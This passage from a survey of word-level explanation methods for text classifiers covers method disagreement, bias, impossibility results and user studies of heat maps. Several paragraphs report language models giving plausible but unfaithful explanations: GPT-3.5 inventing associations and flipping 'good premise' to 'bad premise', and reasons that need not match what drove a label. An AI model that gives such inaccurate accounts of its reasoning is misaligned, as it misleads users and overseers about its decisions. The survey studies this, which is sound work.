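| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and 0.41 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but not of the direction of their effect, while the probe's weights gave some indication of direction but not of importance. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP again had a modest correlation for importance (0.28) and no significant one for direction.

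This is limited evidence against SHAP because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. The two may use the same feature differently, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail the test. The study also covers only one layer of one small model, and most of its correlations were no longer significant after correction.

Averaging SHAP scores across sentences made them worse at indicating the direction of effects. With the linear probe, and counting only active features, scores for a single sentence had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects in that sentence. Scores averaged over 2,000 sentences had a correlation of −0.31. An auditor who combines many maps into one list of important features may therefore still have a fair idea of which features matter, but lose track of which label each one favours.

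Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that had a known effect and checked whether the scores identified the features that changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each too little to stand out. Deletions are also hard to show on a word heat map, because the deleted word is no longer there to colour.

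## Why methods disagree, and what no method can guarantee

An analyst who runs two scoring methods on the same text will usually get two different heat maps. Both may be right, because the methods measure different things, or at least one may be wrong. She can't tell which is the case from the maps alone.

### How far the maps differ

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, the small network from the France example, on SST-2 and four other datasets. For comparison, they trained a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that reads each text in both directions. They scored the words of 500 test texts per dataset and compared the methods' rankings using Kendall's τ:

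τ = (word pairs ranked in the same order − word pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all word pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. These are some of the averages for SST-2:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
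| Attention and LIME | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, are two quick ways to estimate Shapley values. For DistilBERT, only methods that share an underlying technique agree even moderately. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put about 52% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most methods agree much better on the BiLSTM, but mainly for single texts. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the BiLSTM's agreement score for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT falls from 0.87 to 0.25.

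Kendall's τ understates how similar two heat maps look, because it gives every pair of words the same weight, including pairs in which both words are almost uncoloured. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, and only 54 of them include at least one of the top three words. If two maps agreed exactly on the top three and ordered the rest at random, τ would be about 0.28, although a reader would see nearly the same picture. Neely and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence for which almost every method highlights "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01.

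*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) therefore also compares only the top words. The researchers applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic and took the top 11 words from each map, a quarter of the average sentence. The gradient and gradient × input, one of the more similar pairs, shared 61% of these words, while two random selections would share about 25%. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words also had the same rank. This standard is strict, since a word that slips from second to third place counts as a mismatch. Sampling noise alone does not explain the differences, however, because the researchers used enough altered texts that adding more barely changed the scores.

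### What data scientists do when maps conflict

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

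In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. Each prediction was based on seven facts about the defendant. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. These numbers are small, and people may judge highlighted text differently from a chart of seven facts.

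Analysts who choose the map that matches their intuition favour plausible maps over faithful ones. In DeYoung and colleagues' film-review results, the method that agreed best with people had the lowest comprehensiveness. Neely and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying several methods and checking which fit human intuition, though they suggest combining this with diagnostic tests. Without the tests, this advice could be harmful in an audit. If one map highlights "superb" and another highlights an actor's name, an analyst relying on intuition would favour the first, even if the classifier uses the name.

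### Errors and different questions

Leaving a word out and computing Shapley values give different scores for "not good", and neither method is wrong. An analyst with both maps has to decide what she wants to know, and a vote among the methods would not help her. Neely and colleagues doubt that every text has a single ideal ranking. For example, if two sentences conflict because one contains "asleep" and the other "running", neither word is obviously more important.

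This defence does not work for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, because both are designed to estimate Shapley values. The τ between them is 0.04, so at least one almost certainly estimates those values badly for DistilBERT, and some of the disagreement is therefore error.

Agreement doesn't prove that a map is right, either, because two methods can agree on a wrong answer. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree partly because one uses the other's calculation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a classifier so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that lets developers control how much they disagree. This would spare analysts some confusion, but it wouldn't guarantee correct maps. People can also make heat maps misleading on purpose, so an auditor should not rely only on maps from someone who has a reason to hide how a classifier works.

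### Highlights where there is nothing to find

One way to look for errors is to train a classifier on a task where no word matters. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, built three artificial datasets of 20-token texts and gave every text a random label. One mixes "table", "the" and full stops, another mixes full stops and commas, and the third contains different punctuation marks in random order. For each dataset, they fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger relative, ten times with different random seeds. With no pattern to learn, the classifiers did about as well as chance on new texts.

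The team then applied six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and each of the two gradient methods multiplied by the input. They recorded only the top-scoring token in each of 1,000 test texts. A method with no positional bias would score each of the 20 positions highest about 5% of the time.

To compare the patterns of choices, Kamp and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They defined three measures:

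- **Bias-agg** is the distance between a method's choices, pooled over all ten runs, and an even spread.
- **Bias-attr** is the average distance between one method's choices and those of each other method on the same network.
- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between runs that differ only in their random seed, so a high value means that the preferences are inconsistent.

They calculated each measure once for positions and once for types of token. A method that chose one position half the time and spread its other choices evenly would have a Bias-agg of 0.45. If it chose that position three-quarters of the time, its Bias-agg would be 0.65. This table shows Bias-agg, averaged over the six methods.

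| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in nearly every case. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its position score was 0.66, and it gave much more weight to the start of the text. Integrated gradients scored only 0.16 there, but gave more weight to full stops than to commas.

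Kamp and colleagues describe a trade-off between position bias and token bias. ModernBERT had the weaker position bias in 13 of 18 combinations of method and dataset, while BERT had the weaker token bias in 15 of 18. The researchers had suspected that ModernBERT would show less position bias because it represents positions relative to each other, whereas BERT learns a fixed vector for each position. But two networks that differ in size, design and training data are too few to establish a general trade-off. The results show that moving to a newer network does not necessarily make the maps less biased.

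The preferences also varied between seeds, by more than random choices could explain. Bias-cons for position averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, and for tokens 0.19 and 0.23. An organisation that retrains its classifier on the same data may therefore get heat maps that favour different positions or tokens.

For position, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of network and dataset; for tokens, this was true in four of the six. If most methods choose fairly evenly, any method that doesn't will automatically differ from them, so this pattern alone doesn't give an analyst reason to distrust the odd one out. The pattern could also fail on a real task, where the odd one out might be the only method to find a shortcut.

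It is hard to know how much of the bias comes from the methods. A network with nothing to learn still turns the text into a probability, and it may respond more to the first token than to the others, in which case a map that highlights the first token would be faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the network's bias with the method's. But the network can't explain all of the bias, because different methods gave different results for the same network.

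The deletion tests did not expose the biased methods. On the punctuation dataset, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, because hardly any single token affected the probability. Every map still had a top-scoring token, which a display might show in the darkest shade.

Kamp and colleagues also tested natural text, using sentences about subjects such as climate change and traffic. They joined sentences in groups of three, where either all three expressed a cause or none did, and included all six orders of each group. Every sentence therefore appears equally often at the beginning, middle and end, so if a method has no position bias, its top token should fall in each place a third of the time.

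Both networks learned this task almost perfectly, and the biases were much smaller. BERT's maps slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when no sentence expressed a cause. ModernBERT's position bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 on texts without a cause, and ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP on texts with causes. LIME mostly highlighted sensible verbs for BERT, such as "produce" and "weaken", while integrated gradients on ModernBERT also picked out punctuation and topic words such as "climate".

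This helps to reconcile the results with those of Bastings and colleagues, who found that the gradient's norm located nearly every planted shortcut in BERT. A strong signal can outweigh a method's biases, which matter more when a text contains little evidence for its label, as when a classifier clears a harmless post. A moderator should be especially wary of reading meaning into the highlights on such a post.

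### The dispute over attention weights

Disagreement between methods was also part of the original case against using attention weights as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. The BiLSTM produces a vector hₜ for each word, and the attention layer gives that vector a weight αₜ. The output depends on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ, so the weights seem a natural choice for colouring the words.

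They first compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On long film reviews, τ was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leave-one-out scores. With a simpler network, in which each word's vector ignores the surrounding words, τ for gradients rose to about 0.65. It was probably lower with the BiLSTM because a BiLSTM, like BERT, mixes information from other words into each word's vector.

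Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping everything else in the network fixed. Shuffling them among the words often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the probability by no more than 0.01, and they often succeeded. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste", while an alternative highlighted "was" and produced the same probability. They concluded that a reader shouldn't credit either word with the prediction. Shuffling did change the predictions a lot in some cases, such as hospital notes in which a few words clearly indicated diabetes.

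Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. In networks that apply attention first to words and then to sentences, zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the label in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence's weight. High weights therefore indicate importance to some extent, but zeroing the highest one usually did not change the label.

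They next removed items one after another, in order of gradient or attention, until the label changed. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without that mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler network and means that mixing is a large part of the problem.

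Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores but rejected the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, so swapping in other weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any real network would use them. They also pointed out that one explanation can be valid even if others exist.

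Wiegreffe and Pinter began by fixing all the attention weights at the same value and retraining the networks. On two news datasets this hardly reduced performance, so those networks barely needed attention and were a poor test of whether it explains predictions. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary from the seed alone. On the diabetes notes, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less impressive.

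To make a fairer version of the disputed experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival networks. Training rewarded each rival for matching the original network's predictions while using different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ pushes the rival's weights further from the original's. Rivals with very different weights matched the original's performance on all four remaining datasets, so Jain and Wallace's central claim held. But different weights were harder to find this way than by altering them separately for each text.

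The final test gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on the positive label, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
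| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights everywhere, so they are not arbitrary. The rival's weights were worse than equal weights on both film datasets, though they worked well for anaemia.

Neither side settled whether attention maps are faithful. A rival network with the same predictions shows that predictions alone don't determine the map, but the rival may work differently inside. LRP also gives different maps for two networks with identical outputs. The test with the simple network shows that the weights are useful to another classifier, but not how the original classifier used the words. Neither the claim that attention weights are meaningless nor the assumption that the word with the highest weight is responsible for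 the label has held up. An auditor has better options than attention maps, particularly when the network mixes information between words.

These experiments also used older networks with one or two attention layers, while BERT has twelve. Neely and colleagues found that attention rollout had a τ of at most 0.27 with any other method on DistilBERT. They argue that this low agreement is not evidence against attention, because the other methods don't agree with one another either. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments rather than mathematical analysis.

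### An impossibility theorem

For some methods, mathematics does set a limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, study methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change from the baseline, which can be an average over many inputs.
- **Linearity:** if a classifier is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

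Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Suppose an auditor uses one feature's score to decide whether small changes in that feature affect the output. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and specificity the chance of correctly finding none, each for the least favourable classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves 1, since it is right half the time in either case. So without further knowledge of the classifier, the auditor has no guarantee that using the score will be better than guessing. The same is true if the auditor wants to know whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output.

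The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the auditor cares about. Second, the family of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this range with functions made of straight segments outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition.

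A classifier f with one feature, x, shows why the theorem holds. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0, completeness alone fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0).

| Classifier | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

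All three classifiers get a score of 1. Yet a slight increase in x raises the output of the top classifier, lowers that of the middle one and doesn't change that of the bottom one. The score depends on how a classifier behaves at the baseline, far from the input, so classifiers can behave differently near the input and still get the same score. The gradient distinguishes all three, but only for small changes in x.

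Applying this to text takes care, because a word is either present or absent. In a one-word text, f(1) − f(0) gives the exact effect of removing the word. The problem returns with two words, since two classifiers can produce the same Shapley values for "not good" even though only one of them uses "good". A classifier may therefore use a word that looks pale on a SHAP map, and a dark word doesn't guarantee that replacing it with a similar one will have any particular effect.

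The theorem concerns the worst case, and scores may be much more reliable for an organisation's own classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied typical cases. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five datasets of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. They did not test text, where integrated gradients found many of the one-token shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues had planted. Scores can therefore be informative in practice, but they are not guaranteed to be.

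*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which separate scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For example, the phrase "not good" could get a single score of −2, so the effect would not have to be divided between the two words. But someone still has to decide which words to group, and a group score does not show how the words interact.

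Despite the theorem, an analyst can still use SHAP or integrated gradients to account for the total difference from the baseline, because completeness guarantees that the scores add up to it. The scores are also reliable when the classifier is known to be linear. Plain gradients, LIME and leave-one-out scores each lack at least one of the two properties the theorem requires, so it doesn't cover them, but this doesn't make them reliable for every question.

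Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, choosing an exact question and then running the classifier on enough altered inputs to answer it. If the classifier's output can't change too abruptly, they can calculate how many runs are necessary. In their example, an auditor wants to detect whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give at least a 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. By the same formula, testing one feature would take only five runs.

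An auditor who suspects that country names affect a sentiment classifier can put every country into "This film was filmed in ___" and compare the probabilities. This takes about two hundred runs and directly answers the question for that sentence. She would need to test more sentences to learn whether the problem is general, and she has to suspect country names before she can run the test. A heat map with "France" in dark green could lead her to suspect them.

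## Whether readers understand what the highlights say

A dark green "France" can help an auditor find a problem only if she takes the colour to mean roughly what the score means. In experiments, readers mostly treat darker words as more important. But the length of a word and the shade of the word beside it also affect their reading, and they often accept highlights that researchers have placed at random.

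### Long words look more important

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. The researchers presented the shading as the explanation of a sentiment classifier's decisions, but they had chosen each word's shade at random. For each sentence, the crowdworkers answered one question about one word: "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?"

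The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 answers to find out what affected people's ratings. Colour had by far the largest effect, but words in the same shade could still get different average ratings. Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences, and higher for strongly positive or negative words than for neutral ones. A word in a given shade was rated more important when the other words in the sentence were paler. Ratings also rose gradually during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence.

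Two further experiments checked these results. In one, 25 German speakers rated sentences for a supposed fact-checking model, again with random shades. In the other, 60 new participants rated English reviews shaded according to real integrated-gradients scores. The table shows where each factor had a statistically significant effect.

| Factor | English, random | German, random | English, integrated gradients |
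|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Time into the session | yes | yes | no |
| Shade relative to the other words | yes | no | yes |
| Emotional strength of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |

The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret because the statistical model's scale doesn't convert directly into points from 1 to 7. Word length was the only factor that mattered every time.

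Some of this may be reasonable distrust of the map rather than misreading. Participants were asked what mattered to the model, so someone who distrusted the map could sensibly give an answer that differed from it. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. With a real map this could be good judgement, since Kamp and colleagues found that scoring methods sometimes favour full stops when no word matters. Distrust is a poor explanation for the effect of word length, though, because the analysis already allowed for how common each word was and its grammatical role. A simpler explanation is that longer words have larger coloured boxes behind them.

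These habits are unhelpful in an audit. In the first experiment, readers gave extra weight to emotional words, which a sentiment classifier ought to use, and less weight to short or neutral ones. But a shortcut is more likely to be a neutral word, such as a country's name or a term from a message header.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Its 60 participants saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. One was the ordinary heat map. Another was a heat map with corrected colours. The researchers used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important each word would look, and software then darkened the words readers would underrate and lightened those they would overrate. The third display replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave each word's bar the same space, however long the word was.

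Each remedy fixed one problem. With bars, word length no longer affected the ratings, which supports the idea that the coloured area had caused that effect. With corrected colours, ratings no longer drifted during the session, but word length distorted them in a new way. Most of the other effects remained, including the tendency to judge a shade by comparison with the rest of the sentence. The statistical model had predicted that the correction would do much better, removing 94.9% of the distortion in "Great people!" and all of it in "Horrible service."

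People may not like bars under the words, which a developer might still choose because they solve the most consistent problem. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study. XLNet, a network of the same general kind as BERT, suggested a label, and the display marked words in the abstract according to their attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated background colours 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars 1.75. They also reported more frustration with bars (49.4 on a workload questionnaire) than with background colours (30.3) or no highlights (27.8).

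Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and these bars varied in length beneath the text, unlike the bars in the earlier experiment. One study also measured how accurately people read the highlights, while the other measured how helpful they found them. It may be more important that the experts found no form of highlighting very helpful, but rated the helpfulness of the label's probability above 4 out of 5. However, attention weights are a doubtful source of word scores, so the experts may have disliked which words were highlighted more than how they were highlighted.

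### Neighbouring words

People read in phrases, but a heat map colours each word separately, so a phrase such as "New York" can have two different shades. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested how people interpret such shading. They asked the same question as before about words in 150 Wikipedia sentences and analysed answers from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a model presented as a fact-checker.

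With random shades, the effect of a darker neighbouring word depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. If "New" was darker than a medium-coloured "York", readers tended to rate "York" as more important than its own shade warranted. When the neighbour was unrelated, a dark shade made the word next to it look less important. The left and right neighbours also had different effects from each other.

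The SHAP maps also produced leakage and contrast, but in different places. The neighbour on the right of a phrase affected the rating, and the direction of the effect depended on how dark the rated word was. The researchers suspect this is because SHAP scores for neighbouring words are related to each other, while random scores are not. A designer can therefore expect neighbouring words to distort how people read a map, but can't yet predict the direction well enough to correct for it.

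The effect of word length appeared with both kinds of scores, as it had in the other four experiments. None of the participants had special training, but a moderator who reads heat maps every day might learn to ignore the size of the coloured box.

### Accepting random highlights

A reader who interprets a shade correctly must still decide whether the highlighted words make sense as grounds for the label. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, examined how critically people make this judgment. They used RoBERTa to classify ten product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding the five with the highest scores. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted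 words in each review strongly supported the label.

On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real maps and 2.59 of the five random ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they accepted about half of the random maps. Their average score for telling real from random was 6.43 out of 10, compared with the 5 they would have scored by accepting every map. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people see the label and the highlights together and invent a connection between them.

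An obvious weakness of the survey is that a participant who agreed with the label "negative" may have said yes without thinking much about the highlights. RoBERTa is very accurate on reviews, so the labels were probably right. Ten reviews are also very few, and a random choice of words will sometimes include a sensible one.

Even so, the result casts doubt on the 80% acceptance of the real maps, since some of that agreement presumably came from the same willingness to find a connection. This willingness could also affect appeals, because a moderator who sees a removed post with a few highlighted words already knows the label, as these participants did, and may supply the missing reasoning herself.

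### Putting the map into words

If colours are easy to misread, a sentence might be clearer. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) turned integrated-gradients scores for BERT into text in two ways. The first used a program that looked for groups of high-scoring words and put them into ready-made sentences. The second gave GPT-3.5 the document with a score in brackets after every word and asked for an explanation.

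Either way, the text has to leave out most of the words. The researchers measure how much remains by coverage, the share of the total score that belongs to the words mentioned. In the invented map of "This film was filmed in France", the scores add up to 0.70, ignoring their signs, and "France" accounts for 0.58. A sentence that mentions only "France" therefore has a coverage of 83%. A long review with many middling scores would need a much longer sentence to reach the same coverage.

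Ten people with a background in computational linguistics rated the explanations from 1 to 7, on 80 film reviews and 120 news articles.

| Form | Easy to understand, films | Easy to understand, news | Helpful for guessing the label, films | Helpful for guessing the label, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4.35 | 5.02 | 4.73 | 5.26 |
| Ready-made sentences | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.46 | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.88 | 5.77 | 5.80 | 5.63 |

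Participants clearly preferred GPT-3.5's explanations, although on news these did not help them guess the label more accurately. The ready-made sentences were slightly easier than heat maps for films but not for news, so putting scores into words is not enough alone. In a questionnaire, participants particularly valued document summaries and associations, such as a remark that certain words go with positive experiences.

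But none of that is in the scores. GPT-3.5 added associations to 90% of its explanations for news and 47.5% of those for films. It also changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one film review, and for one news article it named "group" and "growth" as important when they had some of the lowest scores. It misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of the film explanations, apparently because it confused a negative score with a negative review. It also tended to leave out high-scoring words that seem unimportant to people, such as "the" or "of". An auditor would want to know about these words, so she would be better off with the ready-made sentences, which can only repeat words that have high scores.

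GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer copying errors. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a newer model, Llama 3.3, to explain the scores from eight methods. Llama is prompted to describe the scores and not to offer its own account of the decision, so that the text stays consistent with the map. Nobody has yet shown that these explanations help readers, because the tool's 20 test users tried it before the developers added them.

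*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested a much more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 128 participants saw seven kinds of explanation chart, once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, the text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26. It raised understanding least (0.19) for the only word heat map, which explained a model that guesses a person's job from a biography. The gain in trust for that heat map (0.14) was not statistically significant.

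Participants already rated their understanding of the heat map at about 4.2 without any text, so the rating had little room to improve. They felt more confident with the heat map than with any other chart, but that confidence is not very reassuring given the experiments on word length and neighbours. The differences in gain between the seven charts could also be due to chance.

Some of the extra trust may not have come from understanding. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, so participants read in its text about a heat map of a circuit board that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This would make most people trust the system more, whether or not they understood the heat map.

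### Letting readers group the words

Another way to deal with phrases is to score them as units. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets the user decide which words belong together, then estimates a Shapley value for each group by leaving out whole groups at a time. This also saves computation, since five groups have only 32 possible combinations, however long the text.

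In one example, GPT-4o mini has to say whether a restaurant suits a customer who doesn't eat raw meat, and it answers no. The user first gets one score per sentence, which shows roughly where the reason lies. The user then separates out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", and the new map makes the reason plain. A faithfulness score based on deleting and inserting the groups of words rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

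Ten people used the tool to make explanations for five kinds of task. Six had experience with machine learning and rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7, while the four novices rated it at 3.0. Both groups said the tool helped them understand the language model. Four other people, all of whom work with AI, then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods that also group words. They chose the hand-made explanations as most helpful 64% of the time, against 28% and 8% for the automatic ones.

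The preference is encouraging, but it comes from only four judges. Users who choose the groups can also unintentionally pick ones that confirm what they expect, so the tool displays the faithfulness score as a safeguard. Grouping also takes time. An auditor might have enough time to do it for a few puzzling documents, but a moderator with a long queue would not.

### Highlights against written reasons

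The largest direct comparison between highlights and written explanations is *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026), which concerns fake product reviews. The researchers first asked ten people how they recognise a fake. The interviewees mentioned cues such as a lack of detail about using the product, an inconsistent story, and an author who seems to be selling something. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review as real or fake and gave reasons in everyday language. They then used a second prompt to have the reasons rewritten to suit shoppers in a hurry.

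For the comparison, 166 online shoppers each saw six reviews. Each review came with ChatGPT's written reasons and a copy with the words coloured according to their LRP scores. Participants compared the two explanations on several criteria, using a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better).

| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
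| Trust | 1.22 |
| Support for decisions | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

This is a strong preference, but probably not six separate findings. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, and most of the other ratings were nearly as closely related. Only mental effort was somewhat less correlated with the rest. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that people may have formed one overall impression and answered most questions from it.

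All the ratings also measure participants' perceptions. "Ease of understanding" means that participants felt they understood, and "support for decisions" means that they felt helped. The study did not measure whether their decisions improved. Persuasive reasons are useful only if the label is right. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews in the study correctly, so its reasons always supported the correct label. Nobody knows whether they would have been just as persuasive if ChatGPT had mistaken an honest review for a fake.

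The two explanations were also about different systems, since the highlights explained a separate classifier and the written reasons accompanied ChatGPT's own label. The researchers say their prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's logic, and they did not test whether either explanation was faithful. The prompt told ChatGPT to give the kind of reasons that people give, and a reason it cited, such as awkward grammar, may or may not have affected its label.

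*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a way to check reasons like these by comparing the concepts that most change a language model's answer with those mentioned in its explanation. When applied to three language models on two question-answering datasets, the method revealed plausible but unfaithful explanations, which can make users overconfident. A similar check for a fake review would be to correct its grammar and see whether ChatGPT still calls it fake.

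In their comments, participants said they preferred the written version because it was easy to read and told them about contradictions in a review and what a genuine review would look like. Many said that the highlights seemed arbitrary and gave no reason why a word mattered. One wrote, "I found the word highlighting quite difficult to follow." A few preferred highlighting because it was quick to take in, and some complained that the written reasons were long and repetitive.

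Fake reviews are hard to explain by highlighting words because real and fake ones use much the same words. Naveed and colleagues therefore don't claim that written reasons are always better, and they accept that highlighting can work well for sentiment or hate speech, where single words often carry the meaning. They want explanations to describe how the system reached its label and to point to evidence in the text that a person can assess, and a moderator who has to tell a user why his post was removed needs both.

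Several participants suggested combining the two forms, and one asked for a short note beside the highlights explaining why they were relevant. A language model could easily write such notes, but it could probably write equally convincing ones for words highlighted at random. Before relying on the notes, an organisation could give the model some maps with random highlights and check whether it writes justifications for those too.

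## Whether heat maps help people predict the classifier and catch its errors

A person can find a heat map clear and convincing but still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with the next document. Simulatability studies test this by asking participants to guess a classifier's outputs with and without explanations and comparing how often they are right.

The comparison can be misleading because a map can reveal the label of its own text, and because participants can do well without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, anyone who labels the texts correctly will agree with it 90% of the time.

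### Guessing with the map in view

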